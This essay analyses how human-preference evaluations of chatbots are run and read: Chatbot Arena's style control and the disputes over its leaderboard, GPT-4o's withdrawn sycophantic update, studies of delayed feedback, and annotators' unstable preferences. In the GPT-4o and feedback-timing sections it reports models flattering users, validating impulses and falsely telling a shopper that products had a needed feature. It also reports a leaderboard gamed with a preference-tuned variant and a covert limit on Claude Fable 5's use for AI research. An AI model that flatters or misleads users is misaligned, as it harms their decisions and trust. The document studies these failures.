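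Arena also decides which models to compare, and a single score per model depends on its opponents, as the Borda result implies. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to the match-ups it shows most often.

### Style control

A model can win votes by the way it lays out an answer. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a version of the ranking that adjusts for this. It adds four features of the responses to the Bradley–Terry formula: length, and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. For length, the feature is:

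(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A 520-token answer against a 500-token one gives about 0.02, while a 40-token answer against a 20-token one gives 0.33, although both differ by 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The fit then estimates how much each feature affects the vote, along with the scores:

log-odds that A wins = score of A − score of B + (effect of each feature × difference in that feature)

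Suppose visitors choose the wordier of two models 60% of the time. The ordinary formula scores that model 70 points higher. If its longer answers account for the whole advantage, style control gives the two models equal scores.

After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had done surprisingly well, dropped below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the latest ChatGPT model, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later tested adjustments for emoji and emotional tone.

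Style control resembles what E9(R1), the drug regulators' guideline, calls a hypothetical strategy. The ordinary score describes which responses visitors choose as the models wrote them, while the style-controlled score describes which they would choose if both responses had the same length and formatting. That condition is vague, like "if the patient does not take rescue". An editor could make two responses equally long by cutting padding from the longer one, cutting its examples, or adding detail to the shorter one, and visitors might vote differently in each case.

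Li and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting for length can take away credit that a model deserves, because an answer that sets out its reasoning may be both longer and better. They propose randomised trials to measure the effect of style properly.

Whether style is a bias depends partly on what happens when developers compete for a high score. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes an earlier ranking in which a language model judged the responses. The ranking's designers at first did not correct for length, because human judges had a similar bias. They reconsidered after developers began to use it as a leaderboard. If longer answers win votes, a developer can raise a model's rank by making it wordier, without improving what it tells people.

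The opposing view is that presentation is part of what people want. Li and colleagues write that, for human preference, "it's not just what you say, but how you say it." Someone following a recipe may need numbered steps, so choosing the answer that has them is not a mistake. Presentation differs in this way from screen position, which Arena also corrects for in the votes from converted chats, where visitors favour the model on the left. Nobody wants a response because it was on the left, so this correction brings the estimate closer to the preference that everyone has in mind.

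The ordinary score is the right one for a claim about which responses visitors prefer. The controlled score is more useful to a company that will impose its own format, such as a two-sentence limit on replies, although testing with that limit would be better still. Readers need to know which score they are looking at. In August 2025 Arena made the ordinary formula the default for its search ranking, because style affected votes on search differently from votes on chat. This implies that the text ranking uses style control by default. If so, the win rates in the table above are for responses of equal style.

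### Rankings by category

A category ranking changes the population of prompts but no other part of the estimand. In November 2025 Arena added eight occupational categories, including law, medicine and mathematics, and an "Expert" ranking based on the most demanding 5.5% of prompts.

The order can change between categories even among the best models. In September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 was outside the top three overall but shared first place in coding with Claude Opus 4.6, one point above the overall leader, Claude Fable 5. On 22 November, Arena (2026) ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first both overall and in software and IT, but its lead was 7 points overall and only 1 point in software and IT. Such gaps are too small to establish which model is better, but they show that a clear overall lead can disappear in the category a reader cares about. Scores from different categories aren't comparable, because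 each score is relative to the other models on the same list. The leaders' scores of 1,552 in coding and 1,507 overall therefore don't mean that models are better at coding.

Arena argues that expert prompts separate models more sharply. This helps someone choosing a model for difficult work, and a lawyer has good reason to look at the legal category first. But prompts that separate models well aren't necessarily the ones people need answered, and most visitors ask easier questions. Categories also describe only the prompt, so a vote in the medical category may come from a doctor, a patient or someone testing whether the model knows a rare disease, and only the doctor is likely to notice a wrong dose. Arena can also change what a category includes. In October 2025 it narrowed its coding category to exclude prompts that merely looked like code, and applied the new rule to old votes.

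### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the reply

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the platform's policies favoured a few large companies. They examined 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own models and noticed that one appeared less often than its competitors. The platform (LMArena) published a detailed rebuttal, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

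"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticized private testing. Developers could enter unreleased models under code names, see their scores, and release only the one they liked best. Meta tested 27 variants in a single month before the launch of Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, some would have scored higher than others by chance, so the highest score would probably have been too high.

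LMArena replied that fresh votes after release remove this error. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and pointed out that a figure of over 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. An 11-point lead means a win rate of only 51.6%, but the leading models are so close together that it would have lifted Claude Fable 5.2 from eighth place to third in November 2026. LMArena is right that this advantage fades as new votes arrive. But testing many variants also lets a developer find the one that best suits Arena's visitors, and fresh votes don't remove that effect. LMArena considers this a benefit because the visitors do prefer the chosen model, though other people may not.

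The two sides also disagreed about whether the policy was secret. LMSYS (2024), the research organisation that then ran the platform, had published rules in March 2024 allowing anonymous tests of unreleased models. But LMArena promised in its reply to "explicitly state" that developers could test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules had left this unclear. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now includes this statement, and Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. Arena still shares private test results only with the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and set a public limit, such as three variants at a time.

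Singh and colleagues and LMArena reported different shares of data for open models, mostly because they defined "open" differently. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. LMArena countered that open models accounted for 40.9%, but it included models with public weights whose training data or code may not be public. Singh and colleagues counted those separately, at 29.7%, which brings their total for open models to 38.6%. LMArena confirmed that it deliberately shows the best models more often, to give visitors a better experience.

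A company whose models appear more often in Arena also gets more data to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena fairly objected that the experiment doesn't measure gains in human votes, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge. But those prompts come from Arena, so the result makes it plausible that companies with more data can fit their models to the kinds of prompts Arena visitors write.

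Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had stopped appearing, although the platform listed only 47 as retired. Removal affects the scores of the models that remain on the list. Visitors never compare a retired model directly with its successors, so the formula has to compare them through chains of shared opponents. This works if preferences and prompts stay the same. If visitors now ask harder questions, the retired model's score still reflects its results on the easier ones. LMArena agreed to be clearer about removals and, according to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, has publicly listed newly retired models since June 2025.

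### The Llama 4 variant

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, but the version ranked on Chatbot Arena was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, added the downloadable version to the site and changed its policies.

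Later data suggest the difference was large. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the software behind the rankings, includes a sample ranking in which the experimental variant comes ninth, just ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the text ranking of November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash is 161st and the downloadable Maverick is 260th. The two rankings use different votes and perhaps different adjustments for style, so the gap of about a hundred places is only a rough estimate of the difference between the two versions of Maverick.

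This was a mismatch in the treatment condition. Visitors' votes on the variant may have been sound, but they were evidence about a different model from the one people downloaded as Llama 4. A drug company would make the same error if it tested one formulation and quoted the result for another.

Arena now lists settings more precisely. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has separate entries with a high reasoning setting (1,503) and without it (1,496). Arena's April 2026 rules require developers to keep a newly launched model available to outside software for at least 30 days (Arena, 2026). But they let developers choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Someone who uses the same model in an app with different instructions may get noticeably different answers.

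### What volunteers can establish

The case for Arena is that its voters know what they wanted, whereas OpenAI's labelers had to guess. New prompts arrive every day, so developers can't simply memorise the test. No laboratory is likely to pay for 9 million judgments by people with real questions of their own. Even the platform's critics accept part of this argument. Singh and colleagues said in a conference presentation that large-scale evaluation by users can provide "a valuable signal" if it is done right.

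Paid samples give mixed support for extending the results to other people. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow's participants in the United States and Britain put Gemini 2.5 Pro first, as did the visitors whose votes LMArena used for its sample ranking. But Magistral Medium also placed in the top ten of 28 models among both younger and older paid participants in both countries, while Arena's November 2026 list has a version of it in 293rd place, nearly 200 places below Gemini 2.5 Pro. The versions may differ, and the prompts and voting procedure do differ, but the gap is large enough to be a reason not to assume that Arena's visitors share the general public's taste.

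Visitors also vote as soon as they have read the answers, so they may choose a travel plan because it looks appealing, without knowing whether the museum it recommends will be open when they get there.

For the first and eighth models in November 2026, the ranking supports a sentence like this:

*Among people who chose to visit Arena and vote, each counted as often as they voted, Gemini 4 Carbon at its high setting would be expected to beat Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting in about 54% of blind comparisons, judged immediately on prompts that the voters wrote and Arena's filters kept, after adjusting for length and formatting.*

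## GPT-4o's withdrawn update: user feedback in live use

Unlike Arena's visitors, who come to judge models, ordinary chatbot users come for help, and the company often learns what they thought of a response only if they click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon beside it. In April 2025 OpenAI used such clicks in training an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that month, and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

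### The update and its tests

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety, what users like, and adherence to the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI initially assessed that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the clicks had probably amplified the shift, and that memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the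 clicks.

Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers inside the company reported that the model "felt" slightly off, mainly in its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

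OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI proposed different remedies in its two accounts. In the first, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Users would still be the judges, but OpenAI would ask them later. In the second, it promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Under that rule, expert testers can overrule users, and OpenAI judges the model against the Model Spec instead of by anyone's satisfaction. OpenAI also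 promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models before launch, and announce even subtle updates.

### What the clicks measured

OpenAI lists three measures it uses in A/B tests: thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between side-by-side responses, and patterns of use. It did not publish how many people were in the April test, how long it ran or what it found. The clicks measure immediate approval among people who chose to respond, so they can mislead both because the approval is immediate and because the respondents selected themselves.

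A model's approval rate can rise without anyone being more satisfied, because users choose whether to give feedback. Suppose 10,000 people each receive one response, and 8,000 of them are satisfied. If 3% of the satisfied people click thumbs-up and 6% of the dissatisfied people click thumbs-down, the company records 240 positive clicks and 120 negative ones, an approval rate of 67%. Now suppose a new model satisfies the same 8,000 people but adds a compliment that makes them twice as likely to click thumbs-up. The company records 480 positive clicks and still 120 negative ones, so approval rises to 80%. Training on these clicks would teach the model to compliment users.

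OpenAI defends the user feedback signal by noting that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is a good reason to collect it. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence, because the user may not yet know whether the response was good.

### Approval at once and judgment later

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how the timing of feedback affects a chatbot that advises shoppers. They used DPO to train two versions of a small Llama model, one on feedback given at the end of the conversation and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome, such as the shopper finding out whether the product had a required feature. A larger Llama model played the shopper and gave the feedback in both cases. The researchers then recruited 200 people, who each used one of the two versions. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement,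 and rated the chatbot again. Those who had bought something then decided whether to keep it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that stopped at the first rating would have shown almost no difference between the two. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained on immediate feedback told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did. The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is, because the researchers assigned participants their requirements and one hidden fact could decide whether a purchase was a mistake. In ordinary use, people often don't discover a mistake so clearly.

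In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight volunteers install a browser extension that asked them to rate one of their own conversations with a chatbot, then asked again when an email on a similar subject appeared. The second rating came 44 hours later on average. Of the 71 conversations rated twice, trust fell in 32 and rose in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it no longer applied. These results are suggestive at best, because trust was the only one of five qualities with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), 69% of the captured conversations concerned homework, and one participant said that the repeated questions had encouraged a more critical attitude.

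A much larger dataset comes from Claude, though it has no second rating. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify over 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, or that the user was handing over value judgments and personal decisions to the model. Conversations with moderate or severe signs received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on such advice, for example by sending a former partner a message that Claude had drafted, and often regretted it.

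But approval stayed above average when users had come to hold false beliefs. Most of these users showed no regret, so asking them again later might not have changed the result. The evidence is correlational, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. Severe cases were also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

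Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard Anthropic reward model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They generated 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts and had the model choose among them. Selecting more strongly for a high score made little difference to the share of responses that encouraged users to hand over their judgment. Users' clicks had favoured such conversations more clearly. This fits OpenAI's explanation that its primary reward signal had restrained a tendency that its own users' clicks encouraged, although the two companies' signals may differ.

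Patterns of use are also a flawed measure of approval, because people can want more of something that they enjoy less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some versions used humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest to build a relationship with the user, while others avoided doing so. Participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They did not find these versions more helpful, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Yet the relationship-seeking versions made people sadder when conversations ended and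 more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

Ratings also drift because people get used to a chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. For one group the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, for another it had information from a survey, and for a third it had neither. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. A company that added memory and compared ratings before and after could mistake this drift for an effect of the memory. To tell them apart, the company needs a second group that uses the old version for the same length of time.

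*Position* (2026) argues that feedback from a single session rewards agreement and smooth conversation even when a person would benefit from disagreement. The studies of shopping and personal advice support this, but later judgments can also be wrong. An investor may rate sound advice poorly after bad luck, and someone who has adopted a conspiracy theory may approve for years of the chatbot that encouraged it. A study of "considered judgment" therefore needs to specify when it will ask people and what they will know by then, just as a study of "preference" does. For example, it could measure whether buyers are satisfied a week after buying a product and using it.

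### Events before the rating

In live use, many intercurrent events can occur between a user's first request and the rating. ICH does not treat such events as flaws to eliminate from a trial, because they also happen in ordinary care. Similarly, a chatbot test that locked users into one model would stop them from leaving, but its results would describe conditions that few users face.

| Event | Effect on the rating | Possible treatment |
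|---|---|---|
| Asking for a new answer | Approval may belong to the second attempt | Rate the whole exchange, or count a retry as a failure if the user disliked the first answer |
| Switching model | Later satisfaction partly reflects the other model | Depends on the question, as in the worked test below |
| Leaving | The user may have finished or given up | Record the reason, and treat the two as different events |
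| Refusal by the model | The user may rephrase the request or go elsewhere | Treat the refusal as a response, and what the user does next as the event |
| Automatic routing | The rating describes another model's answer | Make routing part of the treatment condition if the claim is about the product |
| A change in the user's opinion | The user judges by a standard that the conversation has altered | Fix the standard beforehand, or measure something other than the user's opinion |

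The reason for an event often matters as much as the event. Someone who closes a chat after getting a train time and someone who closes it in frustration may leave identical records. In a similar medical example from ICH, a patient recorded as "loss to follow-up" may have stopped taking a drug because it wasn't working. Asking for a new answer is ambiguous too, since a person who wants more story ideas may have liked the first ones.

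A change in the user's opinion is the hardest event to handle. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given a version that tended to endorse the user's actions rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and rated the responses 9% higher in quality. The version published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 participants. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants also trusted the sycophantic responses more and were more likely to come back with similar questions.

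A person will probably think well of advice that helped them feel blameless. Under a treatment policy strategy, their rating counts as it stands. A hypothetical strategy would use the rating they would have given with their original opinion intact, which nobody can observe. Discarding the ratings of everyone who was persuaded would be a mistake, because persuasion isn't a fault in itself and a good tutor changes people's minds too. Developers can reduce the problem by deciding what counts as success before the conversation starts, as Liang and colleagues did with their shoppers' requirements. For advice about a conflict, they could also ask the other person whether things had improved.

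The product may also change during a test. In the last week of April 2025, a thumbs-up for GPT-4o could refer to the update, the update with a new system prompt, or the previous version. Anyone analysing that week's clicks would have to match each one to the version the user had at the time.

### Claude Fable 5 and automatic routing

Patients in a cancer trial may switch treatments partway through. Anthropic built a comparable switch into Claude Fable 5, which it launched on 9 June 2026. It screened requests with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect possible misuse. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt to copy the model's abilities, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. The switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it applied to most requests about biology and chemistry.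 According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards might initially block some harmless requests.

A claim about user satisfaction with "Fable 5" could therefore concern the model or the product. Suppose people prefer Fable's own answers to a rival's 60% of the time, but prefer Opus's answers to the rival's only 45% of the time. If Opus handles 5% of requests, the product's win rate is:

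0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 45% = 59.3%

For a biologist who has 80% of requests sent to Opus, it is:

0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 45% = 48%

The average user would prefer the product to the rival, while the biologist would have reason to choose the rival. Both could be using the same model with the same settings.

Anthropic also said that Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, in the more than 95% of sessions without any switch. That claim doesn't cover the remaining sessions. As with the prompts that InstructGPT's labelers skipped, leaving flagged sessions out of a comparison with another company's model is fair only if the models' answers don't affect which sessions are flagged. In a longer conversation, the answers can affect this. A detailed reply about a plant disease might prompt a follow-up question that the classifier flags, whereas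 a vague reply might end the conversation. Dropping flagged sessions would then remove some of the conversations in which Fable 5 had done well.

*Behold Mythos!* notes that Fable 5 can also refuse flagged requests instead of passing them on. Anthropic used such a blocking mode for its own cybersecurity tests. The same request can therefore get a weaker answer or none at all, depending on the setting, so a study should state which setting it used.

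Users at least knew about these switches. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also covertly limited the model's use for AI research, and reversed the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". An evaluator unaware of the limit would have mistaken a restricted answer for the best the model could give, and no strategy can deal with an event that the evaluator has no record of.

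Some users had to switch for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 for a time after launch. It had also planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions only until 22 June and charge extra after that. Switching for these reasons is not a rejection of the answers, so a month-long study would need to separate these switches from those caused by dissatisfaction.

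### Events and missing ratings

If the claim covers all users, someone who keeps using a model but never clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down has an opinion that the company failed to collect. Their rating is missing data, and the lack of a click is not an intercurrent event. The company can address this without changing the estimand, for instance by surveying a random sample of users and following up with those who don't reply.

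When a user switches to a rival, the strategy for handling the switch determines whether the user's rating is missing, just as it does for a measurement after a trial patient takes rescue medication. A company using a treatment policy strategy still needs the user's final opinion, while one that counts every switch as a failure already has the value it needs. A rating of a blocked answer can't be missing because it never existed, like a reading after a patient's death.

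### A worked live test

In this hypothetical test, a company randomly assigns 1,000 users to start with model X and another 1,000 to start with model Y. For a month, any user may switch to a rival's model. At the end, all 2,000 say whether they are satisfied with the help they are now getting, so no ratings are missing.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 800, of whom 640 satisfied | 950, of whom 722 satisfied |
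| Switched to the rival | 200, of whom 150 satisfied | 50, of whom 20 satisfied |
| Satisfied, whichever model they ended with | 79.0% | 74.2% |
| Satisfied and stayed | 64.0% | 72.2% |
| Satisfied, among those who stayed | 80.0% | 76.0% |

In the *treatment policy* comparison, X leads by 4.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.7. This comparison is useful to someone who is deciding where to start and can easily switch later. The lead does not mean that X gives better answers, because 150 of the 790 satisfied users in the X group had switched to the rival.

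A *composite* that counts every switch as a failure favours Y by 8.2 points, with a margin of about 4.1. A company that wants to satisfy people with its own product might choose this measure. Both results are too large to attribute to chance, and they differ only in the value they give to a satisfied user who switched. The treatment policy comparison counts that user as a full success and the composite counts them as nothing. If each counted as a fraction *w* of a success, the two models would tie when:

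640 + 150*w* = 722 + 20*w*, so *w* = 0.63

Anyone who counts such a user as worth more than 63% as much as a satisfied user who stayed should favour X. The company should choose this percentage before it sees the results.

Missing ratings would cause a different kind of uncertainty. If the company lost contact with everyone who switched, the treatment policy figure for X could be anywhere from 64.0%, if none of them were satisfied, to 84.0%, if all were. For Y, the range would be 72.2% to 77.2%. The lowest figures equal the composite results, but they depend on a pessimistic guess about people whose satisfaction is unknown. The composite results follow from a decision about what counts as success, so they would stay the same even if the company reached every one of those users.

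A *hypothetical* strategy depends on whether the users who switched would have been satisfied if the rival had been unavailable, which the test did not record. If 20 of the 50 who left Y would have been satisfied, Y's figure would be 74.2%, and X's would be higher only if more than 102 of the 200 who left X would also have been satisfied. That seems unlikely if they left because of bad answers, but quite possible if they left because their employer had bought the rival's product. The company would need their reasons for leaving and their earlier ratings, and preferably another group of users who had agreed to go without the rival for a month.

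A *while on treatment* strategy requires each person's last rating before switching, along with its date. If 60 of the 200 people who left X and 15 of the 50 who left Y had been satisfied at that point, the satisfaction rates would be 70.0% for X and 73.7% for Y. Some of those ratings might come from the second day and others from the fourth week. If a model causes people to leave early, their ratings have less time to fall, so the company should also report how long people stayed.

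A *principal stratum* strategy would require the company to identify the people who would stay with either model. Comparing satisfaction among those who stayed in each group, 80% against 76%, compares different kinds of people. If we assume for simplicity that everyone who would stay with X would also stay with Y, then about 800 people in each group would stay with either model. They make up everyone who stayed with X, but the 950 who stayed with Y also include about 150 people who would have left X and may be harder to please.

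If 75 of those 150 were satisfied with Y, then 647 of the 800 people who would stay with either model were satisfied with it, or 80.9%. Y would be slightly ahead of X in the group that the strategy is about, even though it trails by four points among everyone who stayed. If 120 of the 150 were satisfied, Y's figure would be 75.3% and X would lead. Y's figure could be anywhere from 71.5% to 90.3%, depending on how many of the 150 were satisfied, so the test can't determine which model this group prefers.

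The shortcut assumes that treatment has no effect on who experiences the event, which ICH warns is very difficult to justify. Here 20% of users left X and 5% left Y, so the assumption is false. The company could try to predict who would stay from information it had before the test, such as how often people had changed models. It could also give the same people each model in turn and record when they leave, which is easier with software than with most drugs. But a month with the first model may change what people expect from the second.

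## Annotators who have no settled preference

The calculations so far assume that annotators already had the preferences they reported. An annotator who had no view until the question came up may have no preference to estimate. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and argues that developers should find out whether annotators' answers are preferences before debating how to combine them.

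### Stable, weak and absent preferences

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, preference training rests on three assumptions: each person has a preference about a given response, the annotation task captures it, and combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. Other researchers have already challenged the third assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that the first two always hold.

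They think the assumptions are reasonable when one response is clearly better than the other, but less reasonable for judgments about harm, political neutrality or emotional support. Someone with a stable preference gives the same answer later or when the question is reworded. Someone with a weakly formed preference constructs an answer on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so the answer carries some information but may change with the wording. Someone with no preference answers because an answer is required, which survey researchers call a "non-attitude". Mistakes such as misreading the scale are a separate category.

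Psychologists and survey researchers have documented unstable preferences for decades. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions had little correlation with the answers they had given months earlier. Other studies found that people may choose one option over another and then rate the rejected one higher, or react differently to the same odds when they are described as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate".

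Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar inconsistency in PRISM. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same participant had rated, and in 136 of them (20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of those, the prompt, response and model were identical. One participant gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as absent preferences, 14 as constructed ones, 4 as mistakes and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view.

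These figures describe only inconsistent answers, so they don't mean that most annotators lack preferences. The classification also depended on the researchers' view of whether anyone could care about the content, which is why all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic remarks count as absent preferences. The inconsistency could also come from the comparison, because PRISM participants rated opening answers side by side. A person with stable tastes might score a greeting highly beside three poor ones and lower beside a warmer one. The repeated ratings show that scores are unstable, but they are weaker evidence of why.

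The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests are. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent half of the annotators also rated requests 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. The scale may partly explain why less consistent annotators gave lower ratings, since a person who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency could then remove lenient people along with careless ones.

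Absent preferences can do more than add noise. Suppose 60% of annotators have a settled preference between two responses, and 55% of them prefer A. If the other 40% choose at random, A still wins:

0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 50% = 53%

But people without a preference may fall back on a habit. If they pick the longer response 70% of the time, and B is longer, A loses:

0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 30% = 45%

A single answer can't show whether an annotator has a settled preference. Asking again later, rewording the question and swapping the order of the responses would all help. However, these checks miss differences in how annotators interpret the question. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be consistent, but averaging their answers mixes answers to two different questions.

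### Annotators' changing state

Working conditions could also shift answers in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under sustained distress may come to favour responses that offer immediate validation. They let the reward depend on the annotator's state *s*:

P(A preferred to B, given x and s) = σ(r(x, A, s) − r(x, B, s))

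A reward model fits the average of annotators' probabilities of choosing A, over whatever states they were in. If 20% of labels come from people whose state raises their chance of choosing A by 15 percentage points, the average rises by 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift. Shared conditions also make annotators less independent. If their choices have a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, then 1,000 annotators give about as much information as 48 independent ones.

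Training can enlarge a small shift. Moving a preference from 50% to 53% raises the difference in reward by about 0.12. With a drift penalty of strength τ = 1, this multiplies the odds of the favoured response by 1.13, but with τ = 0.1 it multiplies them by 3.3.

All these inputs are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit and five predictions but report no data on preference annotators. The evidence they cite on psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. Only companies that hold annotators' work records can test their most direct prediction, that annotators' preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing material.

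### Prompts with several acceptable answers

An annotator may also have a clear opinion that the task cannot record. Asked when Malaysia became independent, an annotator might accept both 1957, when Malaya gained independence, and 1963, when it joined other territories to form Malaysia. Forcing a choice between the two would record a preference the annotator doesn't have.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not, with no limit on how many they could accept. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses, judged by three participants. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority support. Picking the most accepted response to each prompt made response A look dominant, with 57 wins to C's 14, but a majority accepted A on 79 prompts and C on 73. On 44 prompts there was no unique winner.

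Chua and colleagues interpret the extra responses as expressing different cultural or practical perspectives, but the 79% is not evidence of this. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If each judgment were an independent draw with that chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have two or more responses accepted by a majority. The written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted some practical advice, and two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

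A developer who wants to know whether people would find a model's answers acceptable should ask them directly and report the share who say yes. But someone who accepts two responses may still strongly prefer one. Recording both acceptability and choice would distinguish win rates that reflect strong preferences from those that reflect arbitrary choices between two acceptable answers.

### Methods that assume a true label

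Many engineers start from the opposite assumption: each comparison has a correct label, which annotators report imperfectly. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, define it as the label that would result if annotators made no errors. Their method gives each annotator a reliability η, the chance that the annotator's label is correct. If the model currently gives probability *p* to the annotator's choice, the probability that the label is correct is:

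w = p × η / (p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η))

Training then counts the recorded label with weight *w* and the opposite label with weight 1 − *w*. The annotator's new reliability is the average of *w* over all their labels.

This can catch errors. In one example, the task was to give a single number for a document's topic, but the recorded label favoured a response that gave the number and then continued with a string of unrelated problems. The method estimated about a 4% chance that this label was correct.

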